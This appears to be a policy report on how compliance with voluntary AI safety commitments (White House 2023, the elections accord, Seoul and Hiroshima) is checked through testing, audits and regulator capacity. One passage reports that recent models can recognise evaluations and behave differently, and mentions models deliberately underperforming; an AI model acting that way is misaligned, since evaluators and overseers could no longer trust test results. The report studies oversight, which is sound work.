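# How compliance with voluntary and high-level AI commitments is checked: testing, audit and the capacity of regulators

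## What has to be checked, and what checking requires

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a series of public promises to governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report on them and let outsiders examine them. Many of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models of their time. Most of the promises are voluntary commitments, which no law requires a company to make or keep. Many are also high-level commitments, which state a general aim, such as safe models or appropriate security, without measurable criteria for meeting it.

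Voluntary commitments are often vague too, but the two properties cause different problems. A voluntary commitment can be exact, such as a company's promise to publish its test results on the day of release, and a binding law can be vague, such as one that requires only "adequate" protection. A checker may have no right to see the evidence for a voluntary commitment, and even with all the evidence may be unable to tell whether a company has kept a vague one.

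### Why governments accept broad promises

Voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching an aim, and they can apply across countries with very different legal systems (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Broad wording has a separate rationale, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains using the example of motorway speeds. A legislature can set a limit of 70 miles per hour or tell drivers to go at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the numerical limit permits, and a camera can check whether they keep to it, but somebody has to judge in each case whether a speed was reasonable.

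A legislature may still prefer a broad principle when nobody yet knows which specific rule would make an activity safe. Schuett and colleagues thought this was roughly the situation with frontier AI in 2024, because the risks were poorly understood, model testing was closer to an art than a science, and most of the expertise was inside the companies. They made an exception for reporting duties, which they thought could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They supported broad principles on the condition that regulators and third parties closely monitored how developers complied and that governments urgently built up expertise. Without that oversight, each company alone would decide what the principles require of it.

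A voluntary promise can fail in several ways without anyone breaking a law. A company may decline to sign, sign and change nothing, carry out only part of the promise, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. Often nobody is assigned to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues add that the public signature can then give the impression of significant action where there may be none.

### Four degrees of legal force

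What a checker can do about such failures depends on the legal force behind the promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can require the actor to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment).

A promise alone guarantees none of these. The company announces it and the government welcomes it. Outsiders then compare the promise with whatever the company later chooses to publish, and the only sanction for breaking it is embarrassment.

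When a promise includes public reporting, the company agrees to publish an account of what it has done, sometimes in a common format. This provides some information, but nobody else has checked the account, and the company can usually stop reporting without penalty.

Signing a code backed by law is voluntary, but the legal duty behind it applies whether or not a company signs. A company that follows the code has an accepted way of showing that it meets the duty, and a company that stays out has to show this by other means. Technical standards in the EU can have a stronger effect, called a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that meets the standard is treated as meeting the law. Because the duty is legal, a regulator can question companies and punish them if their answers are poor.

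A binding duty in general terms applies whether or not the company agrees to it. For example, a legislature might require developers to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines for breaches, but not specify how much they must do. This is legally the strongest of the four arrangements, but it may be harder to check in practice than a precise code, because the regulator has to settle what the duty means before it can show a breach.

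*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes early norms about access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can realistically demand later.

### Three jobs for a checking body

Evaluations assess technical risk by testing what a model can do or how it behaves. They require machine-learning engineers, specialists in fields such as virology or hacking, and a good deal of computing power. The hardest part is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that ordinary questions leave hidden, for instance by giving the model tools or training it further. Schuett and colleagues note that a developer's own staff have an advantage here, since the best technique differs from model to model. Outside testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and catch obvious problems but cannot design new tests, according to Charnock, Tlaie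 and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators need no special legal power while the company consents, but a company with no legal obligation to allow testing can shorten or cancel it.

Finding unregistered deployments means looking for AI systems in use that somebody should have declared to an authority or the public but did not. This requires a duty to declare and usually a register, an official list in which AI systems must or may appear, so that inspectors can check the systems they find against it. Some undeclared systems are used openly, and an inspector can look for them from outside by searching app stores, reading procurement contracts or following up complaints. This work needs investigators more than AI researchers.

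Other systems never leave the company, such as a model that only its staff use or a training run that it never announced. Brundage and colleagues would look for these through whistleblowers and through compute accounting, which means checking the computing power a company has against the uses it declares. They concede that compute accounting is technically difficult and that the less intensive audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. A search inside a company also depends on legal authority to demand documents, model access or interviews, with a penalty for refusal, because a company with something to hide has little reason to open its records voluntarily.

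An audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation's claims and practices meet stated criteria. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked who could audit a developer against its own safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They rated specialist evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews, and the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise but high on compliance experience. No type of firm rated high on everything, so they suggested combining firms. A contract is enough to give an auditor access, but an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a motive to be lenient.

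Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance from adequacy. A company that fully follows its framework would pass a compliance review, but the framework can still be too weak to keep people safe.

Even a good evaluation cannot replace an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about a company's flagship model can mislead if the company also runs riskier versions internally or for particular customers. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on its depth and length, which they grade into four levels of assurance.

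### What each kind of access can show

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box (full view). Homewood and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues, add the documents, records and people an auditor may want to see. The table lists all these kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Claims it can test | Claims it cannot test |
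|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | How the product behaves for ordinary users; whether its safeguards stop common misuse | What the model could do without safeguards; anything about the state of the model before release |
| Queries to the model before release | Whether known tests bring out a dangerous ability in time to act on it | That an ability is absent, since no tester can try more than a sliver of the possible inputs |
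| A version with safeguards removed | How capable the model is at worst; whether a poor answer reflects inability or refusal | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
| Some internals, and the right to train the model further | Abilities that plain questioning misses; more exact estimates, from the probabilities behind each answer | Whether the company has other, riskier models |
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and internal activity | Hidden behaviour that appears only when testers intervene inside the model | Whether staff followed the company's procedures |
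| Internal documents and logs | Whether tests took place, when, and who approved the release | Whether daily practice matches the paperwork; what the company left out |
| Interviews and observation of staff | How decisions happen in practice, including pressure to cut corners | Technical properties of a model; whatever staff are afraid to mention |
| Records of computing power | Whether a large training run went undeclared | Small runs; anything at all, if the company can alter the records |

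Authors define white-, grey- and black-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of how to investigate AI incidents, grey-box access means having the logs and instructions that a business customer holds, but not the model's internals. The study's typical example of black-box access is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. Deeper access is possible only if whoever holds the model cooperates or a law requires them to provide it.

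Testers with deeper access to a model's internals could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights, and companies give this as a reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, supervised rooms and confidentiality agreements can probably contain the risk, as they do in other industries.

A harder problem is that recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, which evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, said the model's low rate of deception might have reflected its awareness of the test. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect auditors with access to a model's internals to investigate whether it is underperforming on purpose. On either view, a good result is weaker evidence than it looks if the test examined only the model's answers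 to questions.

### One promise turned into six questions

Nearly every word of the promise "we will test for dangerous capabilities before release" is open to interpretation. A test could be an afternoon of casual questions. "Dangerous" has no defined threshold. "Release" may or may not include use by the company's own employees or a preview for chosen customers.

Homewood and colleagues describe a way to close such gaps that auditors already use in finance and technology. The company or reviewer first writes down the required outcome, then lists concrete controls that would achieve it, and the reviewer marks a sample of them as implemented or not. Wang and colleagues similarly broke the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the promise about dangerous capabilities, the questions could be as follows.

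| Yes-or-no question | Evidence | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing began, had the company written down which capabilities count as dangerous and what result would reveal each? | A dated framework or test plan | Anyone, if the company published it |
| Did it run a test for every capability on that list? | Results and logs | The company; outside evaluators, for their own tests |
| Did the tests include a version without safeguards and a documented attempt at elicitation? | Description of methods; transcripts | The company; outside evaluators, for their own tests |
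| Was the tested version the one that the company released? | Version records; a statistical comparison of the two | The company's engineers; an auditor with some access to internals |
| Did the tests finish before anyone used the model for ordinary work, inside or outside the company? | Dated records of testing and of first use | The company; early customers, for their own use |
| Did the person who approved the release have the results at the time? | Approval emails, minutes, an interview | Managers and the board; an auditor or regulator who can obtain them |

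A member of the public may be able to answer the first question and perhaps part of the second. Even a skilled evaluator with the model's weights cannot answer the last two, because the answers are in company records. Besides yes and no, a checker needs to be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise, a company that did the work but didn't disclose it would get the same result as one that did nothing.

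None of the six questions covers whether the company acted on what it found. The company promised only to test, so it could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still score full marks.

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules encourage box-ticking and gaming, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Precise questions carry the same risk, because a developer could satisfy all six with easy tests. Somebody with technical judgement still has to decide whether the tests were any good, and to revise the questions as models change.

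### Promises that nobody can break

Some commitments are worded so that a breach is hard or impossible to show. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so it complies whether or not it consults an expert. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called its risk thresholds "speculative", which makes it hard to show later that a model crossed one. Homewood and colleagues, who collected both examples, propose if-then wording that names the condition under which a company must consult an expert, so that a reviewer can check whether the condition arose and what the company then did.

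A promise can also be so broad that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept it. The White House commitments included "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues found it difficult to judge what would satisfy either. Other promises may not apply to the company that made them. Several companies met the commitment to label AI-made sound and images because they made no models that produce any.

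Brundage and colleagues give an extreme example, a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm this claim and learn almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

### The components of regulatory capacity

Whether anyone can carry out these checks depends on regulatory capacity, which has six components:

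- staff: how many people do the checking, as distinct from research or writing guidance;
- skills: whether they include engineers, subject specialists, auditors, investigators and lawyers;
- money: how large and how secure the budget is, and who provides it;
- computing power: whether the body can run and repeat tests without relying on the company;
- access: which of the kinds in the table above it obtains in practice, and for how long;
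- legal power: what it can demand, from whom, and with what penalty for refusal.

Official documents often mention resources and expertise without providing for them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading national policies, therefore distinguishes policies that acknowledge these needs from those that set aside funds and require particular expertise. It also assesses whether a specific body is responsible and whether agencies have a formal procedure for sharing information. Laws on regulators' capacity can be as vague as the commitments those regulators are meant to check. The EU's AI Act, in a passage quoted in *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (2025), requires member states to give their authorities "adequate" resources and a "sufficient" number of permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding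 of AI.

Skilled people may be the hardest requirement to meet. Governments generally struggle to recruit technical specialists, and according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI. The shortage is worst for expertise in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Public bodies that set up AI oversight at the same time also compete with one another for the same few candidates. Broad duties make the shortage a bigger problem, because each case then needs someone who can judge whether a developer's conduct was good enough.

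## The White House commitments of 2023, scored from public evidence

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had made eight promises about how they would develop and release AI. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. In July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to 16 companies.

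The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits each company to:

1. red-team its models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), using both its own staff and independent experts, for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
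3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and its own insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-made sound and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, with its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand the technology.

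The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The July text limited promises about particular models to those more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models were weaker than its rivals' could therefore sign without having any model in scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, changed the threshold to the company's own best model, which brought weaker developers in. It also added exceptions, such as limiting information sharing to what privacy law, regulation and the companies' contracts allowed. It is unclear from either text whether the wider scope also applied to the first seven signers.

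Neither version assigns an agency to check on the companies or sets a deadline for them to report. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) mentioned that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. The text provides for outsiders to test models and report flaws, but not for anyone to check whether a company kept its commitments. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). An executive order followed, and the next administration rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the commitments. A company that broke one risked bad publicity and, if it had misled customers, perhaps a case under consumer-protection law.

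### Turning eight promises into 30 points

Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, carried out the first comprehensive check. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments, two to seven for each commitment. Applying these to 16 companies gave 480 questions.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran the same query for each of the 480 questions through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the pages it found. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

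Two of the researchers then separately scored every question, giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole group settled the disagreements. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they did not or if the search found no documents.

A company's overall score is its points divided by 30. Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up almost a quarter of the score, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have only two. If each commitment counted equally, the average score would fall from 53% to 49%, and Stability AI's would fall from 37% to 30%.

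Apple, for example, scored four points out of 30, or 13.3%. It got one point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group convened by a government body, as did all 16 companies. The other three points were for describing its models' abilities in a technical report, for its papers on AI safety and for its work on privacy.

For 14 of the 26 zeros, the scorers found no relevant evidence. For the other 12, they found some but judged it insufficient. Apple, for instance, had described red-teaming its models but had not said which risks the exercise covered, and the criterion requires coverage of misuse, societal risks and national security. Its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) covered its cloud computing system but not its AI. It had announced that it would label AI-made images but had given no evidence of doing so. Its technical report included safety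 results on harmful output and hostile prompts, but these earned no credit, apparently because the criterion requires tests of severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

### The results

The table shows the average for each commitment, with the points of the highest and lowest scorers.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI's points | Apple's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
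| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 3 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 4 | 1 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 2 | 0 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 | 0 |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 5 | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 3 | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 53% | 25 (83%) | 4 (13%) |

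The study's average score differs slightly depending on the source, but the differences don't affect its substance. The published paper gives 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the abstract on the proceedings page gives 52%. The 53.3% figure matches the full grid of scores.

The average score for protecting model weights is 22.9% or 17%, depending on how Palantir is counted. The scorers believed that Palantir did not develop frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default, which produces the 22.9% average. The better-known 17% figure counts Palantir as a zero, making it one of 11 companies out of 16 with that score. Without Palantir, the average is about 18%, and ten of the remaining 15 companies scored zero. On any of these counts, about two-thirds of the companies had published nothing that satisfied the scorers about how they protect their weights.

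Default scores also contributed a lot to the high average for marking AI-made content. The eight companies whose flagship models produce no sound or images automatically received all four points. Those 32 points are an eighth of all the points in the study and include four of Inflection's 11 points. The other eight companies still averaged 83.9%, so the commitment would have ranked first even without the defaults.

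Some indicators separated the companies sharply. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming every danger on the White House's list, and only they had a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to market them, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI.

### Early and late signers

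The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed last and had only about five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues think extra time is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months. They suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better.

A company's score probably depends less on when it signed than on what kind of company it is. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of the September group. Membership alone earned two of the four points for sharing information, but that explains less than seven percentage points of the members' lead of almost 34 over the other companies.

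This evidence does not show that signing changed what any company did. A developer that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would score as well as one that started because it signed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public information cannot settle the question.

### What a zero means

The scoring has no separate mark for inconclusive evidence, so a company can get a zero because it did nothing, because it didn't disclose what it did, or because the search missed the relevant documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that companies bury or remove old pages and that some may not be free to disclose what they have told a government.

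Companies have the best case for saying little about how they secure model weights, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply, with some justification, that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could say more than they do.

The indicators cover only whether a protection exists, and Anthropic could mention its insider-risk programme without describing how it catches people. Still, the 11 zeros show only that 11 companies published no evidence, not how many have weak security. An inspector with confidential access could find out without publishing anything, but nobody was given that job.

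More broadly, the researchers defend relying on public evidence because the promises were prominent and public, the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and one stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust. They concede that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised to make information public. The White House text gives them a little more support. Under the first commitment, companies also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, and the introduction describes a duty to make the results of risk assessments public. A company that publishes nothing on red-teaming or public reporting therefore comes close to breaching its commitments. But those two commitments account for only ten of the 30 indicators. On most of the others, a company could keep its promise in full and still score zero because it had published nothing about it.

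The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. About half of the final answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, and the scorers' rate was roughly midway between that and full agreement. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The reasons given for some final scores also look inconsistent. Google didn't get the point for covering every listed danger because its red-teaming left out the effects of tool use. Anthropic did get it, but Wang and colleagues mention neither tool use nor self-replication in their reason. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is OpenAI's entire lead over Anthropic. The large gaps in the table are some evidence of real differences between companies, but the exact ranking is unreliable.

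### What a point means

A point shows that a company published a suitable document, which is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI received all three points for red-teaming, two for its report on o1 and one for setting up a network of outside experts. A few months before the o1 report, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article marking the commitments' first anniversary, cited a Washington Post story about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o. According to that story, OpenAI rushed its internal tests into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The researchers excluded press reports and were scoring a different model, so the story could not affect OpenAI's score.

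Even the public documents can support opposite verdicts. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher interviewed by Transformer, said OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for bounties and wrote that the company had expanded its scheme to include model issues. The scheme may have changed between the two checks, although the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. Stein-Perlman also thought the commitment's wording was so loose that a bounty that excluded many model problems would arguably comply.

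Wang and colleagues chose to give companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The companies judged themselves even more generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment on sharing information, but the researchers counted this as public reporting. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what evidence would be enough to show compliance, and that companies publish a report after, say, six months on what they did to meet each one.

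### Asking the companies directly

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, used another approach to check a different set of promises. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what companies reported about their progress on the AI Elections Accord, which 27 AI and social media companies signed at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. The signatories made eight pledges about deceptive AI-made election content, including pledges to detect it, respond to it and be open with the public about their policies.

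The 27 companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September. In December the institute wrote to all 27, and 12 replied. Its email to Amazon, which the Brennan Center (2025) released in redacted form, allowed about four weeks for a reply and also asked about the White House commitments. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

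The Brennan Center rated each company on each pledge as having met it, partly met it, or failed to report or make progress, and kept the best rating from the three rounds. It handled irrelevant pledges better than the White House study did, by marking them "not applicable" instead of awarding points. Arm, for example, designs processors and did not need a policy on election content. But the lowest rating did not distinguish companies that reported nothing from those that made no progress, and the higher ratings were based entirely on the companies' own claims, which the center did not verify.

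Many answers contained little that anyone could verify. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Google gave more details that could be checked, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. An outsider could confirm the payment, but would need Google's internal data to learn how much deceptive content its systems caught or missed.

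The accord gave outsiders no way to get such data. It did not require companies to report, so they could ignore all three requests. It set no common measures, so the companies that did answer chose what to count. It also gave independent groups no opportunity to audit the claims. Asking companies directly therefore produced more self-reports, some of them useful, but no independent evidence of whether they were true.

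The Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future elections accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors. A company would then help pay for its audit without being the auditor's client.

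## The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments: international promises checked through company reports

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Unlike the White House promises and the elections accord, these commitments had a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders could then check whether each company had published a framework and grade its contents.

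The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. Besides the main American developers, the signers included Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI in China. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) signed later.

### What the signers promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text's eight numbered commitments. The most important ones are about risk thresholds. A company must say at what point a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose that point and give examples. It must assess each frontier model before deploying it, check how close the model comes to a threshold, and set out in advance what it will do if the model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risks below the threshold,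 it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies also promise to be open about how they carry all this out, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, though only "as appropriate". They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could meet that commitment by explaining that no outsider does.

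The signers also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House promises almost item for item, so companies from outside the United States made much the same promises.

The Seoul text is stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because it says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But it leaves that assessment to companies and lets them change their approach later, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

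### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Magic and Naver followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline, and xAI published a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in March, and the count was still twelve at the end of the year.

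METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

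A company could publish a framework by the deadline and still not fulfil the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported a week after the summit that most signers had not fulfilled every component. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

The Paris summit did little to draw attention to which companies were late. Companies presented their frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the official programme, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

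### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for a framework that does not mention the subject to 100% for one with exemplary provisions, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider").

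The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades companies more broadly. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower protection and military use of AI, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. The table shows both gradings for each signer that either one covered.

| Signer | Framework score, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall company grade, July 2026 |
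|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | not graded | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded | not graded |
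| Cohere | 8% | not graded | not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F |

The percentages are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and frontier AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. It may be fairer to compare the frameworks with what companies already do. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

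Some of the weakest areas bear directly on the Seoul promises. Signers had promised that their documents would make it possible to assess breaches, but the documents have serious gaps. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaching its own.

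Neither grading measures how well a company follows its framework. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so its scores partly reflect how much a company chose to write down, as do the scores for the White House commitments. A company could also earn points for setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, which it disclosed. It had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But it published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

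The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to retrace because, although it published its evidence, the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. Z.ai received a D- for its safety framework although it had published none, and the institute explains that the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither is direct evidence of safe conduct, and the second arguably rewards agreement with a political position.

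Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both gradings, which differ in how they rank Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework contained more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google's relied more on discretionary phrases. The gap is so small that another grader could easily reverse the order by reading a few passages differently.

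### Frameworks that change after publication

A grader also has to decide which version of a framework to assess. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. SaferAI graded version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced two months after the study appeared.

Companies can have good reason to revise their frameworks as they learn more about the risks, but a revision can also remove a provision just before it would constrain the company. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still credited xAI with quantitative thresholds, so some numbers evidently remained,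 but it found no explanation of what xAI would do if a model exceeded them.

By the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their red lines. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised, with no exception for competition, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

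The companies could point out that the Seoul commitments allow their approaches to evolve, but the commitments also require them to give reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. The text does not resolve whether a good explanation is enough to justify any change. If it is, a company could drop its commitment not to deploy an intolerably risky model whenever it wanted to deploy one, as long as it explained why.

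### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, which reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until mid-April. The first version was short, and a fuller one followed at the end of the month.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

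The wording of the commitments gives Google a reasonable defence. AGORA's copy requires companies to assess a model before deployment but sets no deadline for publishing the results. It does not mention model cards, and the closest promise, to report a model's capabilities and limitations publicly, has no deadline either. Google could therefore have finished its tests on time and published the results three weeks after release without breaching the text.

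The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of transparency, because nobody can use a safety report published after release to object before the public starts using the model. Google's description of the release as experimental is also a weak defence, since the text makes no exception for experiments.

Dated internal records could have shown whether Google had completed its tests by 25 March, but nobody had the right to demand them. The Seoul text names nobody to judge compliance and provides no complaints procedure or penalty, and the two governments that announced it gained no power over the signers. Measured against the three conditions for accountability that Rost uses, the public got some information, late, and an argument by open letter, but no competent body could require Google to justify itself or impose a consequence.

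xAI's conduct that summer was easier to judge. It released Grok 4 without any model card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results. An outsider could see the breach, but under the Seoul commitments there was still nobody to rule on it. California and New York have since given some published frameworks legal force.

### A common questionnaire for the Hiroshima code

The G7 countries tried to make companies' reports easier to compare. Their voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, agreed in October 2023, lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks throughout a model's life and publicly reporting its limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a framework for organisations to report how they apply the code.

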